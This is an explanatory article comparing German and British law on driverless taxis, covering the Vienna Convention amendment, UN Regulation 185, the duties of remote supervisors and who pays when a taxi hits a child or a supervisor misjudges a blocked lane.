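The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty, limited what both countries could put in their laws because it requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (FCDO, 2021), published by the British foreign ministry, contains an amendment that treats this requirement as met while an automated driving system is in use, provided that the system complies with the country's technical rules and its law on operating such cars. The new article applies only within that country's territory and took effect on 14 July 2022, according to *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2021), an entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Germany had passed its Act a year earlier, and the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport presented technical supervision as consistent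 with the Convention. Germany may therefore have required a supervisor to comply with the treaty as well as for safety.

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for approving automated driving systems. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes two parallel texts, a global technical regulation and a UN Regulation, numbered 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Manufacturers must have a safety management system and present a safety case showing that their cars pose no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Countries have six months to object to Regulation 185 after the UN notifies them, so it can't take effect before late December 2026. It will then bind only countries that haven't objected or opted out (United Nations, 2026). The rules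 may make it easier to sell one design in many countries, but they don't decide who pays after a crash.

### One child and one removal van

Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling at 30 kilometres per hour, or 8.3 metres per second, when a child runs out from behind a parked car eight metres ahead. With braking of 8 metres per second squared, the taxi needs 4.3 metres to stop. It must therefore start braking within:

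*(8 − 4.3) / 8.3 ≈ 0.44 seconds*

A round trip to a remote operator takes 0.3 seconds over a good connection. Both the German Act and the British Act leave split-second decisions to the car. A German supervisor has no duty to be watching. In Britain, a car wouldn't count as self-driving if someone on the operator's staff were watching in order to intervene.

The remote person has duties after the taxi stops. In Germany, when the taxi is in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers immediately and take any steps needed to protect traffic, which could include calling the police to close the lane. In Britain, the details of these duties will depend on the operator's licence.

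If the taxi hits the child, her family in Germany can claim from the keeper's insurer without proving that anyone was at fault. In Britain the insurer has to pay for an accident that the car caused while driving itself. If the car braked as well as possible, the insurer might argue that the child caused the accident by running out. A British claim is still simpler than a product liability claim, but the British rule may be less generous than the German one.

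If a removal van blocks the taxi's lane in Germany, the taxi stops, proposes crossing the solid line, and waits for the supervisor to approve. In Britain, drivers may already cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle when the road is clear, so the taxi may not need anyone's permission to cross. It might still ask a person whether the van is parked or waiting in a queue.

| | Germany | Britain, once the rules are in force |
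|---|---|---|
| The child: who decides whether to brake | The car | The car |
| The child: who pays | The keeper's insurer, without proof of fault | The car's insurer, if the car caused the accident |
| The van: what a remote person may do | Release a manoeuvre, but not steer | Probably answer questions, within licence rules still to come |
| The van: who is responsible for a bad answer | The keeper, and the supervisor if careless | The self-driving entity for the driving; the operator for its licence duties |

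In Germany, if a remote supervisor wrongly says that the way is clear and the taxi hits a cyclist, the keeper's insurer pays. The insurer can look at the records to see whether the supervisor had a usable picture. If she did and still missed the cyclist, she may also be personally liable.

Responsibility is harder to predict under British law. The self-driving entity is responsible for how the taxi drives, while the operator oversees the rest of the journey, so it is unclear which would answer for a remote worker's mistake about an approaching cyclist. One company may hold both roles, as Waymo would if it developed the software and ran the taxis, and the regulator would then know which company to pursue. If a bus company ran taxis with another firm's software, each could blame the other. The licensing rules could prevent this by stating who must check a remote answer before the car acts on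 it.
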